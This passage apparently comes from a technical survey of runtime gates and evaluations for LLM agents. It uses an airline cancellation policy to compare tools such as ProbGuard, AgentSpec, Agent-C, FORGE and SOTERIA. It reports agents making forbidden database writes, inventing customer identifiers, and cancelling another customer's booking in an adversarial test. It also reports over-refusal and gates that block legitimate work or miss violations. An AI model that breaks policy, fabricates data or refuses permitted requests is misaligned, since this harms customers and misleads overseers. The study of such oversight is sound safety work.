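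For a few of the airline's tools, engineers could write such a model. Suppose a customer wants to change flights, the booking system does not allow her to hold two tickets, and the airline requires her to get a new seat within ten minutes of losing the old one. Other customers may buy any free seat at any moment unless it is on hold. In this game, cancelling the old ticket first is a losing move, because somebody else might buy the last seat on the new flight. The shield would permit the cancellation only after the agent had put the new seat on hold, and could complete the booking itself if the agent did not book in time. Nobody could write a comparable model for an agent that browses the web or emails strangers.

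One response is to keep the automaton without solving the game. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) translate temporal-logic requirements for tool calls into automata that both gate live calls and score recorded traces. They prove that the two verdicts agree if the requirement is a safety property and the stated assumptions about the environment hold. However, neither the test nor the gate checks whether the agent can still guarantee that the requirement will be met. The gate blocks a call only once no continuation could satisfy the requirement. It would let the agent cancel the old ticket without a hold, because a new seat might still be available.

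Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, instead learn a model from the agent's own traces. Experts first choose a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. A program then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another. If the traces contain $n_i$ moves from state *i*, of which $n_{ij}$ went to state *j*, and $k_i$ different moves from *i* are possible in principle, the estimated probability of moving to *j* is

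$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}.$$

The 1 added to each count gives a possible move a nonzero probability even if it never appears in the traces. For example, if all 30 recorded moves from a state led to the same safe state, and one unsafe state was also possible, the estimated chance of moving to the unsafe state is 1/32, or about 3%. A model checker uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

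Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with 30 traces for each task:

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

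Stopping the robot at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. Warnings kept about 80% of the completed tasks and prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs. The warnings were only text, though, so the robot could ignore them.

Wang and colleagues counted false alarms only in a second experiment, on a driving system that does not use an LLM. Safe drives triggered no false alarms with θ at 0.3, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At 0.3, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, so some were too late to be useful.

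A shield guarantees that no permitted action can lead to a violation, as long as the model covers the environment. ProbGuard's method can at most give an estimated probability that is probably close to the true one. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces for 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.1, far more than the 30 they used. The calculation also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. If the experts leave out a fact that matters, more traces will not correct the error.

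The tank's model lists what could happen after each action, whichever agent takes it, so the same shield works for any agent. ProbGuard's learned model instead records what one agent tended to do in its surroundings. If the airline switched to a new LLM or rewrote the agent's instructions, the old counts would no longer describe the agent, and the airline would have to collect new traces, most likely from its test suite. The certificate and the gate would then be based on the same conversations, and neither would cover a kind of request that the testers never thought of.

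## Can one written policy produce both the tests and the runtime gate?

A written policy, such as the airline's cancellation rule, means the same thing whichever LLM runs the agent, whereas a model learned from one agent's traces is no longer valid once the airline changes its LLM. The airline could therefore write the rule once, in plain English, and derive both its test suite and its gate from it. But neither can run on English, so a person or a model has to translate the rule into test cases and scoring rules for the test suite, and into executable rules for the gate.

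Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) announced two open-source tools. ASSERT turns written requirements into tests, and the Agent Control Specification (ACS), described earlier, is a format for runtime gates. Developers run ASSERT to find where the agent breaks the policy, add ACS controls where they would prevent those failures, and run ASSERT again to confirm that the agent has improved.

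### From a requirement to a scored trace

According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, ASSERT uses a language model to expand a plain-language description of the behaviour into definitions and edge cases, and then into a list of permissible and impermissible behaviours. For the airline, the impermissible ones would include cancelling a 30-hour-old non-refundable ticket and refusing to cancel a refundable one. Policy experts can correct the list before the next stage.

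ASSERT then generates test conversations. The developer names the dimensions that matter, and ASSERT spreads the cases across them so that easy ones don't dominate. The airline might choose fare type, age of booking, login status and how hard the customer pushes. ASSERT runs the agent on each case and records a trace of its replies, tool calls and intermediate decisions. An LLM judge then compares each trace with the relevant item on the list and returns a verdict, a reason, the policy item it relied on, and the turn or action that determined the verdict.

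ASSERT reports different kinds of failure separately. In Microsoft's worked example, a travel-planning agent showed 40% over-refusal and 60% policy violation on the same five scenarios. Anyone adding a gate needs both numbers, because a stricter gate may reduce violations but increase over-refusal.

In Microsoft's internal studies, ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as a simpler generator, and separated strong systems from weak ones more than four times as clearly. Its judges typically agreed with human annotators in 80–90% of cases, while the humans agreed with one another in about 90%. That level of agreement may be good enough for comparing two versions of an agent, but it is far too coarse to establish that fewer than 1% of conversations contain a forbidden write. Microsoft warns against treating such an evaluation as a compliance certification.

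### Eight places to consult a rule

ACS does not interpret the requirement. It fixes when software consults a rule, what information the rule receives, and what the host application does with the answer. Microsoft lists eight points at which an application can consult a rule:

| Point | What the rule can inspect | Possible use for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent start-up | Configuration and environment | Refuse to start with an untested tool |
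| Input | The customer's message | Detect an attempt to manipulate the agent |
| Before a model call | Everything about to reach the model | Remove card numbers |
| After a model call | The model's response, before software acts on it | Detect a plan to contact another customer |
| Before a tool call | The tool's name and arguments | Apply the cancellation rule |
| After a tool call | The result, before the model receives it | Screen a document for planted instructions |
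| Output | The final reply | Stop a false claim that a flight is cancelled |
| Agent shutdown | The state at the end of the session | Log unresolved requests |

Microsoft's launch announcement counts only five checkpoints (input, LLM, state, tool execution and output), so a developer should work from the more detailed list.

At each point the rule receives a record in a standard layout. The record contains the item under inspection and a snapshot of the session, and it can also include annotations, which are findings from classifiers, data-protection scanners or LLM judges that ran beforehand. A rule about manipulation can use a classifier's finding, while the cancellation rule uses only the fare, the time and the login. If the rule crashes or the evidence for it cannot be gathered, ACS fails closed, blocking the action. During an outage the airline would make no forbidden cancellations,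 but it would also wrongly block every eligible customer who tried to cancel.

Developers write the rules in an existing policy language such as Rego. In Microsoft's example, one rule file forbids an agent to email outsiders and produces the same refusal in a Python program and a Node program. Teams therefore don't have to rewrite the same rule for each framework, which is a common source of inconsistency. But if the Rego misstates the policy, every program will misapply it in the same way.

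### Where the two sides meet

ASSERT and ACS start from the same English requirement but translate it separately. A language model drafts ASSERT's list of behaviours, and a developer writes the rule for ACS after reading which tests the agent failed. The second ASSERT run compares the two translations. If the developer misread the 24-hour limit as 48 hours, test customers with 30-hour-old bookings should expose the mistake, provided ASSERT's translation is correct.

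This comparison is much less useful if the developer writes the rule to fix particular failures. A rule that blocked only the ineligible fare codes in the test suite would raise the second score but leave real customers with other fare codes unprotected. The second run should therefore include newly generated cases.

Other designs, such as the automata of Xiao and colleagues, translate the written policy into a formal rule only once. The airline then maintains one rule instead of two, but the tests and the gate both depend on that rule being right and on the notation being able to express the policy.

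### Three notations for the gate

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with three parts: a trigger that names an event, a check that lists conditions, and an enforcement that specifies what to do if they all hold. One rule triggers on a bank transfer, checks that the recipient is not a family member, and asks the user to confirm. Other enforcements stop the agent, make it reconsider, or carry out a preset action. The rules are easy to read, but somebody has to program each condition as a function, and most of the translation from policy to code happens in those functions. For the airline, the rule would be "before `cancel_booking`, if not eligible, stop", and the function that checks eligibility would have to encode the whole policy.

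With hand-written AgentSpec rules, a simulated household robot carried out none of its hazardous tasks. Without them, it carried out up to 79% of those in the worst category. The rules reduced the share of safe tasks it completed only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the risk descriptions in the test collections, so the results are better evidence that AgentSpec can express such rules than that the rules would catch unfamiliar hazards.

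*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which is designed for rules about order, such as "authenticate before opening an order". It works while the LLM is still choosing its action. Once the LLM has drafted a tool call, a solver (a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together) checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the draft and has the LLM try again. With an open model it can rewind to the start of the call, but with a commercial one it has to resend the whole prompt. Rules can also require a later action, such as recording a refund after a cancellation. Agent-C cannot force the LLM to take that action, so a session that ends without it ends in an error state.

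On an airline benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 70% of tasks without Agent-C and in 100% with it. Its safe success rate, the share of tasks completed correctly with no violation, rose only from 42% to 43.5%. GPT-5's rose from 38% to 42.8%. The 100% is largely expected, because Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C releases satisfies the formal rules, and the score is based on those rules. They also ran AgentSpec with their own translation of the policy. With the open model Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec followed the airline policy in only 79% of tasks, but its safe success rate was 38.7%, slightly higher than Agent-C's 35.8%.

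The third system, FORGE, comes from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. It keeps a graph that links each message, tool call and result to the earlier events that may have influenced it. A rule can therefore block an email to an outsider if both a secret file and an untrusted document lie somewhere in its history, even though the email looks harmless by itself. The rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. In slightly simplified form, the airline's rule would be:

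```
MayCancel(b) :- LoggedIn(), Refundable(b).
MayCancel(b) :- LoggedIn(), HoursSinceBooking(b, t), t < 24.

Deny(a) :-
    Actions(a),
    is_tool(a, "cancel_booking"),
    b = tool_arg(a, "booking_id"),
    not MayCancel(b).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first two lines give the two ways a booking *b* can qualify. The last rule denies any action *a* that would cancel a booking that does not qualify, and a denial overrides any permission.

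Datalog treats every fact it cannot derive as false. This is safe for `MayCancel`, which fails if the booking system reports neither the fare nor the time, so the gate refuses. It is unsafe for the email rule, because if nothing records that a document was untrusted, the condition for a denial is never met and the email goes out. Reviewers therefore have to check what happens when each fact in a rule is missing.

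Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with three models on a later version of the airline benchmark. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81%. FORGE refused 93 calls in 68 of the 600 conversations, and 52 of those 68 still ended in success. It explains each refusal so the agent can look for a permitted alternative. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS, an earlier version of FORGE, raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

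FORGE's policy against planted instructions interfered much more with ordinary work. On a benchmark of such attacks, it cut the attackers' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A rule for whether an instruction really came from the user is much harder to write than a rule for cancellation eligibility, which depends on a few facts in a database, and a cautious approximation blocks a lot of legitimate work.

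### One policy, two incomplete translations

The benchmark that Palumbo and colleagues used has a policy in English. The benchmark's designers translated it into a scorer, and Palumbo and colleagues separately translated it into Datalog rules. An audit of where the two translations differ gives an idea of how much a translation leaves out.

The retail half of the policy forbids most actions before the customer has authenticated. In 1,368 conversations without a gate, agents looked up products before the customer had authenticated 32 times, in 17 conversations. Thirteen of those 17 conversations received full marks, because the scorer mostly compares the final state of the database, which a lookup doesn't change. The Datalog rules cover these lookups, so comparing the gate with the test showed that the gate was stricter.

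Such a comparison cannot reveal a requirement missing from both the test and the gate, because their results will still agree. For example, the policy also says that an agent may make only one tool call at a time, but the scorer does not check this and the Datalog rules do not enforce it. Agents broke the rule in about 34% of the airline turns that contained tool calls, with or without the gate.

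A translated rule can also be weaker than the original. FORGE's airline rules require the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to a booking, but they accept any confirmation given earlier in the conversation, even one about a different booking. A customer's agreement to a new seat on one flight therefore meets the confirmation requirement for cancelling another.

### How well do models translate policies?

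Writing formal rules takes expertise that many organisations lack, so most of these projects have tried using an LLM to write them. Dantas and colleagues report in their survey that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into a formal planning language described the same problem as the original text. Current models may well do better, and a short business rule is probably easier to translate than a whole planning problem. But the fact that translated code runs without errors doesn't show that it has the same meaning as the original.

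Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write AgentSpec rules. For the household robot, 95.6% of the actions that these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Some rules were too broad. One was based on a vague instruction not to pour liquids "to prevent unsafe results", and it banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Other rules were too narrow. One was based on a traffic law that limits speed to 30 km/h in fog or rain, but it applied the limit only in the fast lane. The rules for code tended to protect the sensitive files named in o1's examples and miss similar ones.

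Wang and colleagues could find these errors because they had test cases whose correct answers did not come from o1's rules. Kamath and colleagues' experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that test cases can miss errors if they are too easy. The rules that Claude wrote for Agent-C scored the same as the hand-written ones on ordinary retail tasks, with 100% conformance and a safe success rate of 42.11%. But the two printed versions of one rule, for the tool that opens a customer's record, are not equivalent, although Kamath and colleagues describe both as correct. The human's version requires the record to belong to the customer who authenticated, while Claude's requires only that some authentication succeeded, so a customer who had identified herself could ask for somebody else's record. Ordinary customers presumably don't ask for this, which would explain why the scores did not differ.

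### When test and gate share the mistake

Suppose the airline's policy says that the agent may cancel "for logged-in customers with refundable fares or bookings under 24 hours old". The airline means the first of these formulas, but a translator could easily produce the second:

$$A \wedge (R \vee t < 24) \qquad\qquad (A \wedge R) \vee t < 24$$

In the Datalog version, the only difference is that the second line lacks `LoggedIn()`. Under the second formula, anyone with a booking number can cancel a booking made today, even without logging in.

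If the airline scores its tests with the same rule, a test in which a stranger cancels a two-hour-old booking counts as a success, and the gate allows the same call in production. As with the misread time zones, both checks are wrong in the same way, and adding test cases won't reveal the error because the same rule scores them all.

Separate translations would probably reveal this error. An LLM judge working from a list that included "cancels a booking for somebody who has not logged in" would fail the trace that the gate had allowed. The disagreement would not show which side was right, but it would prompt somebody to reread the written policy. Two translators can still make the same mistake, particularly if the sentence is ambiguous or the same LLM writes both translations.

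### What a review of the specification can catch

A manager who has never seen Datalog can still check the rule if someone turns it back into cases. Three yes-or-no facts (logged in, refundable, under 24 hours old) give eight combinations, and the two formulas disagree on the two where the booking is recent and nobody has logged in. The manager can immediately answer the question "Should a person who hasn't logged in be able to cancel a booking made an hour ago?" A real policy with 20 such facts has over a million combinations, too many for anyone to read, but the airline could get two translations and have software pick out a few cases where they differ.

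Palumbo and colleagues recommend two checks on any translated policy. A coverage check tests whether every requirement in the text has at least one formal rule, and would have caught the missing limit of one tool call at a time. A faithfulness check tests whether the text justifies each formal rule, and would have flagged the bad-weather speed limit that applied only to the fast lane. Software can also search the rules for contradictions and find the conditions under which they would allow a sensitive action. For the airline, searching for any cancellation that can succeed without a login would expose the missing `LoggedIn()`. These searches may be incomplete when rules refer to themselves, as the rules that trace influence through FORGE's graph do.

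Some of FORGE's airline rules depend on facts extracted from the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for extra bags. A rule only names the fact, so reviewing the rule can't show whether the fact was extracted correctly. Testers have to check the extraction against real conversations.

A perfect translation also wouldn't repair a mistake in the policy itself. The airline's rule requires the customer to have logged in, but it doesn't require the booking to be hers. Any logged-in customer could have a stranger's refundable ticket cancelled, and the coverage and faithfulness checks would both pass because the formal rule matches the written one. A tester who ignored the rule and tried to cancel somebody else's flight would find the problem in minutes. Kamath and colleagues included this attack among their adversarial tasks, and the agent cancelled the other customer's reservation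 when the guardrail relied on another LLM to apply the written policy.

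## Do evaluations and gates agree when measured on the same LLM agents?

In the retail audit, the scorer gave full marks to conversations in which the gate would have blocked a call. Researchers have to score the same conversations in several ways to find out how often tests and gates disagree. Im did this for 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. Two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, each attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks. They attempted every task three times without a gate and three times with each of three gate settings.

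### One set of conversations, four scores

Im's first score compared the final database with an answer key. For the second, an LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini) read the conversation and the tool calls, but not the answer key or the policy. For the third, the same judge also received the policy. The fourth used the simple rule described earlier, which checks whether a write occurred if the task called for one, and whether none occurred if it didn't.

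Organisations tend to treat the first two scores as interchangeable, but their verdicts often differed:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Final database correct | 1,136 | 17 |
| Final database wrong | 929 | 78 |

The answer key and the judge agreed on 56.2% of conversations. The airline agent's success rate was about 53% according to the answer key and 96% according to the judge. When the judge scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but a judge that passed about 95% of conversations and chose at random which ones to fail would still agree with itself roughly 90% of the time.

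An answer key can also be wrong, so two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the key or any automatic verdict. They recorded whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. After weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 conversations, Im found that final-state scoring matched the human labels on correct handling of the request 82% of the time, the simple rule 77% and the judge 58%. On policy compliance, none of the automatic scores did better than answering "compliant" every time, which would have been right in 69% of cases. The two annotators agreed with each other about compliance in 65% of conversations at first, and in 74% after a meeting to clarify the criteria.

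The annotators confirmed 11 forbidden writes in the sample. In the main set-up the judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im had shortened long transcripts to fit the judge's input, so he repeated the test with complete transcripts and added two stronger judges:

| Scorer | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about writing caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
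|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Final-state scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The simple rule's perfect result on the 11 forbidden writes was guaranteed, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if the task called for no write and one occurred, which is exactly what the rule checks. The middle column is a fairer test because it also includes missing writes and writes with the wrong content. The rule caught fewer than half of the errors in that column. In most of the errors it missed, a write was due and the agent made one, but it changed the wrong thing or acted at the wrong time.

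The policy had almost no effect on the weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol far too strict. With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the people found no fault. An airline could therefore go from approving an agent to rejecting it by changing only its judge's prompt.

### Why the gates made little difference

Im's gates also used GPT-4.1 mini with the policy in its instructions. This verifier checked each write the agent proposed. In the first setting, a rejection was only logged and the write went ahead. In the second, the agent could redraft the write twice, but the last draft went ahead even if the verifier rejected it too. Only the third setting could stop a write, by ending the conversation and handing the customer to a person.

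Without a gate, 11.1% of conversations contained a forbidden write. The rate was 19.3% for the airline but only 0.8% for the shop, where a gate had almost nothing to prevent. Im compared matching conversations with no gate and with the strictest one. For the airline agent based on GPT-4.1 mini, 11 pairs had a forbidden write only without the gate and 4 had one only with it. For the airline agent based on GPT-4.1, there were 9 of each. Neither comparison showed a statistically significant difference, though with so few cases the test could have missed a moderate effect.

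The strongest trend was against the gate. For the retail agent based on GPT-4.1, the gate turned 17 of the simple rule's passes into failures and only 4 of its failures into passes. This difference was not significant either after correction for eight comparisons, but the recorded traces suggest a cause.

In one conversation, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order. The agent looked up the order and got a 1,304-character result, which listed the status as pending at about character 950. To keep the verifier's input short, the gate's software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message, so the verifier never received the status. The verifier rejected the write five times, and its last four rejections cited the lack of anything in the conversation confirming that the order was pending. The gate then ended the conversation. Redrafting the write could not have helped,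 because the draft was correct.

In a second conversation, the gate's software dropped the customer's authentication. The software normally passed on the last 20 messages, but only the last eight if the total exceeded 6,000 characters, and the customer had identified herself before those eight. After three rejections, the agent gave up on the write. The log recorded the conversation as completed, with no block. Retail was more exposed to this kind of error because 59% of its tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% of the airline's.

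Ferrando's condition fails in these cases. Two orders whose records differ only after character 800 look identical to the verifier, so it must be wrong about one of them if only one is pending. The same kind of truncation had affected the files that Im prepared for the human annotators, but he fixed it before they began.

The LLM judge passed both conversations that the gate had spoiled, because the agent had stayed polite. So the same small model with the same policy was far too lenient as a judge and at least sometimes too strict as a gate. An airline that monitored its service with this judge would have missed both the forbidden cancellations and the wrongly refused customers.

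Im confirmed the missing evidence in only two conversations and did not rerun the experiment with a repaired verifier, so it is unclear how much of the overall result the missing evidence explains. Both agents were models of the same generation from the same company, and the second annotator was a colleague of Im's. The percentages may not carry over to newer agents, but a gate that loses part of its evidence will make this mistake no matter how good the agent is.

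### Counting only the safe successes

Final-state scoring can reward an agent that broke the rules on the way to the right result, while a count of blocked actions can reward a gate that prevents all useful work. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used the safe success rate, which avoids both problems. For conversation *i*, let $R_i$ be 1 if the final database is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $V_i$ be 1 if the agent committed any violation and 0 otherwise. Over *n* conversations, the rate is

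$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i).$$

If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but violates the policy in 25 of those 60, its safe success rate is 35%.

Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 conversations on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with two small open models. In the gated version, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and checked it against a list of safety rules. A rejected action went back for revision, but after three rejections in a row the last proposal went ahead anyway.

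| Model and domain | All successes, no gate | All successes, gate | Safe successes, no gate | Safe successes, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifiers intercepted up to 94% of the non-compliant actions that agents proposed, yet safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Sah and colleagues call the overhead of this checking the verifier tax. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the agent without one.

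The agents almost never finished tasks safely even without the gate, so the table does not show that the gate made them unable to do so. The question is why intercepting so many violations helped so little.

The gate and the audit disagreed partly because they used different criteria. The audit counted made-up identifiers as violations. In one conversation without a gate, a customer was reluctant to share her details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test environment accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Invented identifiers appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. But the verifier's instructions required it to approve any tool that searches for a customer's identity, because the agent needs such tools to authenticate people. A verifier that followed its instructions would have approved the John Doe search, and the audit would then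 have failed the conversation. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that accepts an identifier only if it appears in an earlier tool result. An airline would also have to accept identifiers that the customer typed.

### What a blocked agent does next

According to Sah and colleagues, agents failed to find a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions, and either repeated themselves or stalled until they ran out of turns. Allowing more attempts would probably not have helped. In 28 conversations the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, for the same reason each time, and only one of those conversations succeeded.

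Agents sometimes recovered from a rejected action by refusing the customer's request. One customer demanded a refund, claiming to have booked ten hours earlier, but the airline's record showed a non-refundable booking more than 24 hours old. The agent still planned to issue the refund. After the verifier rejected this plan, the agent explained the policy, held to it when the customer insisted, and transferred the customer to a person, which counted as a success on the benchmark. Recovery is harder when the customer is entitled to what they want and the agent has to find another way to provide it.

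The low recovery rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Across all conversations with a verifier, 21.3% succeeded when there was neither a rejection nor a tool error, and 18.7% succeeded when there was a rejection but no tool error. A rejection by itself therefore made little difference to agents that failed most of the time anyway. When a conversation had both a rejection and a tool error, the success rate fell to 7.7%, though some of that fall may reflect harder tasks.

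Dantas and colleagues surveyed the field in August 2026 and found no independent replication of the verifier tax. They rated the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low". Stronger agents provide a better test of the tax because they have more safe successes to lose.

### Do stronger agents pay the tax?

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, tested four newer models on τ²-bench with no gate and with three existing ones. NeMo Guardrails has an LLM judge each action, AgentSpec applies the trigger-and-check rules described earlier, and Agent Behavioral Contracts checks conditions before and during execution. He and colleagues also built a gate of their own, SOTERIA, which gives the agent a plan to follow. The safe success rates were:

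| Model | Airline: no gate | Airline: three existing gates | Airline: SOTERIA | Retail: no gate | Retail: three existing gates | Retail: SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 40–50% | 60% | 20.2% | 15.8–19.3% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 26–36% | 62% | 34.2% | 28.1–38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 22–26% | 70% | 31.6% | 23.7–29.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 50–56% | 88% | 46.5% | 29.8–38.6% | 90.4% |

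On the retail tasks, the existing gates lowered safe success in 11 of 12 combinations of model and gate, which is better evidence of a verifier tax than the original study's. On the airline tasks, safe success was higher than with no gate in seven combinations and lower in five. Each agent attempted each task only once, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8 to 17 points in retail.

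SOTERIA did better because it gives the agent a plan to fall back on after a refusal. Before any tool runs, the LLM writes a plan with branches, such as "look up the booking, then cancel if it is under 24 hours old, otherwise decline". A program verifier checks whether every path through the plan satisfies the formal rules, and the LLM repairs the plan if any path does not. A monitor still checks every call at runtime, and if it blocks one, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan.

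Only part of the gain came from the gate. For GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, an unverified plan without any blocking raised safe success from 34% to 44%. Verifying the plan and building it from reusable parts raised the rate to 50%, and adding the monitor raised it to 60%. SOTERIA cost about four times as much per task for this model. Its 100% compliance is measured against its own formal rules, some of which He and colleagues corrected or added while auditing the results.

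Kamath and colleagues reported similar gains without a plan. Besides the small airline gains already described, Agent-C raised safe success in retail from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 71.0% to 73.6% for GPT-5. For the open model Qwen3-32B, safe success rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. Kamath and colleagues claim that Agent-C achieves full compliance without losing utility, but they count a task towards utility only if the agent also complied with the policy. Their figures therefore show that customers received more compliant service, but not whether the agent completed as many requests in total as before.

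In the same experiments, DynaGuard, an LLM that judges each action against the written policy, raised Qwen3-32B's compliance in retail from 38% to 77% but cut its safe success from 25.5% to 9.6%. Another gate doubled safe success with the same agent and tasks. The effect on safe success therefore depends on the particular combination of agent and gate, so an airline can't look up one figure that applies to gates in general.

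### How much does a refusal cost?

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) varied only the message the agent receives after a refusal. It tested five Qwen models on 278 tasks each, with the gate's rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Without a gate, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks, counting unsafe completions. When the message stated only that the call had not run, they completed 68.9%, a significant drop. When it also included the broken rule and a hint, they completed 70.9%, not significantly different from having no gate.

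The agents still rarely recovered from a denial. They later met the missing requirement and carried out the denied action in 5.5% of cases after a bare refusal and in 9.1% after a refusal with an explanation. Overall success barely changed because many of the denied actions were unnecessary or should never have happened. About a third of the 1,702 calls the gate stopped were malformed or used tools the agent did not have, such as settings on the customer's own phone. Others were cancellations that the policy forbade outright, so no recovery was possible. A low recovery rate is therefore a problem only for actions to which the customer was entitled.

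The number of blocked calls is also a poor measure of how much harm a gate prevents. Without a gate, the same models completed at least 33 forbidden changes to the database. That is far fewer than the 1,702 blocked calls, though those come from twice as many conversations and include repeated attempts.

Sankar and colleagues also had an LLM judge review the conversations. It flagged 88 of the conversations in which the gate gave explanations, although the gate had approved every call that ran. The judge was wrong about some of them. For example, it objected to 18 activations of phone roaming, which the policy allowed because the customer was abroad. In others, it found requirements missing from the formal rules or confirmations that the system had recorded incorrectly. Reviewing the disagreements exposed faults in both the judge and the gate that using either one alone would not have revealed.

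Results outside customer service vary just as much. *AgentGuard* (2026), which tests learned guardrails on a programming agent, reports a loss of useful work in 55 of 300 runs and identifies continuing safely after a block as the main remaining problem. In *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), where agents negotiate sales, 42 of 50 episodes included a successful recovery and ended in a valid agreement. Recovery may be easier in negotiation because a seller whose price is refused can often name another, while a programmer may need a different approach to the whole task.

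High accuracy on recorded runs is not enough to predict such effects. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to detect policy violations by web agents. It classified complete recorded runs with 90% accuracy, and averaged 85% when given only the first one to five actions. As a live gate, it raised the share of tasks completed in compliance with policy only from 10.2% to 16.3%. Even when a classifier correctly identifies an action as forbidden, the agent may be unable to find a permitted one.

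### Certifying the agent together with its gate

Let $S_0$ be the agent's safe success rate without a gate. The gate spoils some conversations that would have been safe successes, a share *L* of the total. It also rescues some that would have ended in failure or a violation, a share *G*. The safe success rate with the gate is then

$$S_1 = S_0 - L + G.$$

In He and colleagues' comparison, the LLM gate lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safe success in retail from 46.5% to 38.6%, so *L* exceeded *G* by about 8 percentage points. Tests of the agent alone measure only $S_0$. Replaying recorded calls through the gate shows which ones it would refuse, but not what the agent would do after a refusal, which *L* and *G* depend on. Measuring $S_1$ therefore requires running the agent and the gate together.

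The agent and its gate should therefore be certified together, as with the simulated drones. For an LLM agent, the gate includes the software that gathers the gate's evidence and the message the agent receives after a refusal. Im's 800-character limit was enough to block a legitimate order change, and the wording of a refusal changed how many tasks Sankar and colleagues' agents completed.

The certificate should report more than safe success, because that measure treats harmless and harmful failures alike. On a set of 43 long tasks involving files and documents, NeMo Guardrails reduced GPT-5.4 mini's violations from 42 to 16. Safe success fell from one task to none, so by that measure the gate made things slightly worse. An airline might accept more transfers to a clerk in exchange for fewer forbidden cancellations. To make that choice, it also needs the violation rate and the rate of false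 blocks, and it needs people to check a sample of the verdicts used to calculate all three measures.

The airline should still report the results without the gate separately, because they can differ widely from the results with it. Claude Opus 4.6 violated the policy in 18% of the airline tasks without a gate and had no recorded violations behind SOTERIA.

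## How much of what an agent does can its gate see?

Claude Opus 4.6's clean record behind SOTERIA comes from a benchmark in which the agent could act only through the tools provided, and He and colleagues wrote the rules that defined a violation. An airline's live agent might also have a script runner that nobody connected to the gate, and the airline's policy will contain requirements that nobody has turned into a rule. The number of violations a gate reports therefore means little without its coverage, which has four parts:

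| Coverage of | What to measure | A gap at the airline |
|---|---|---|
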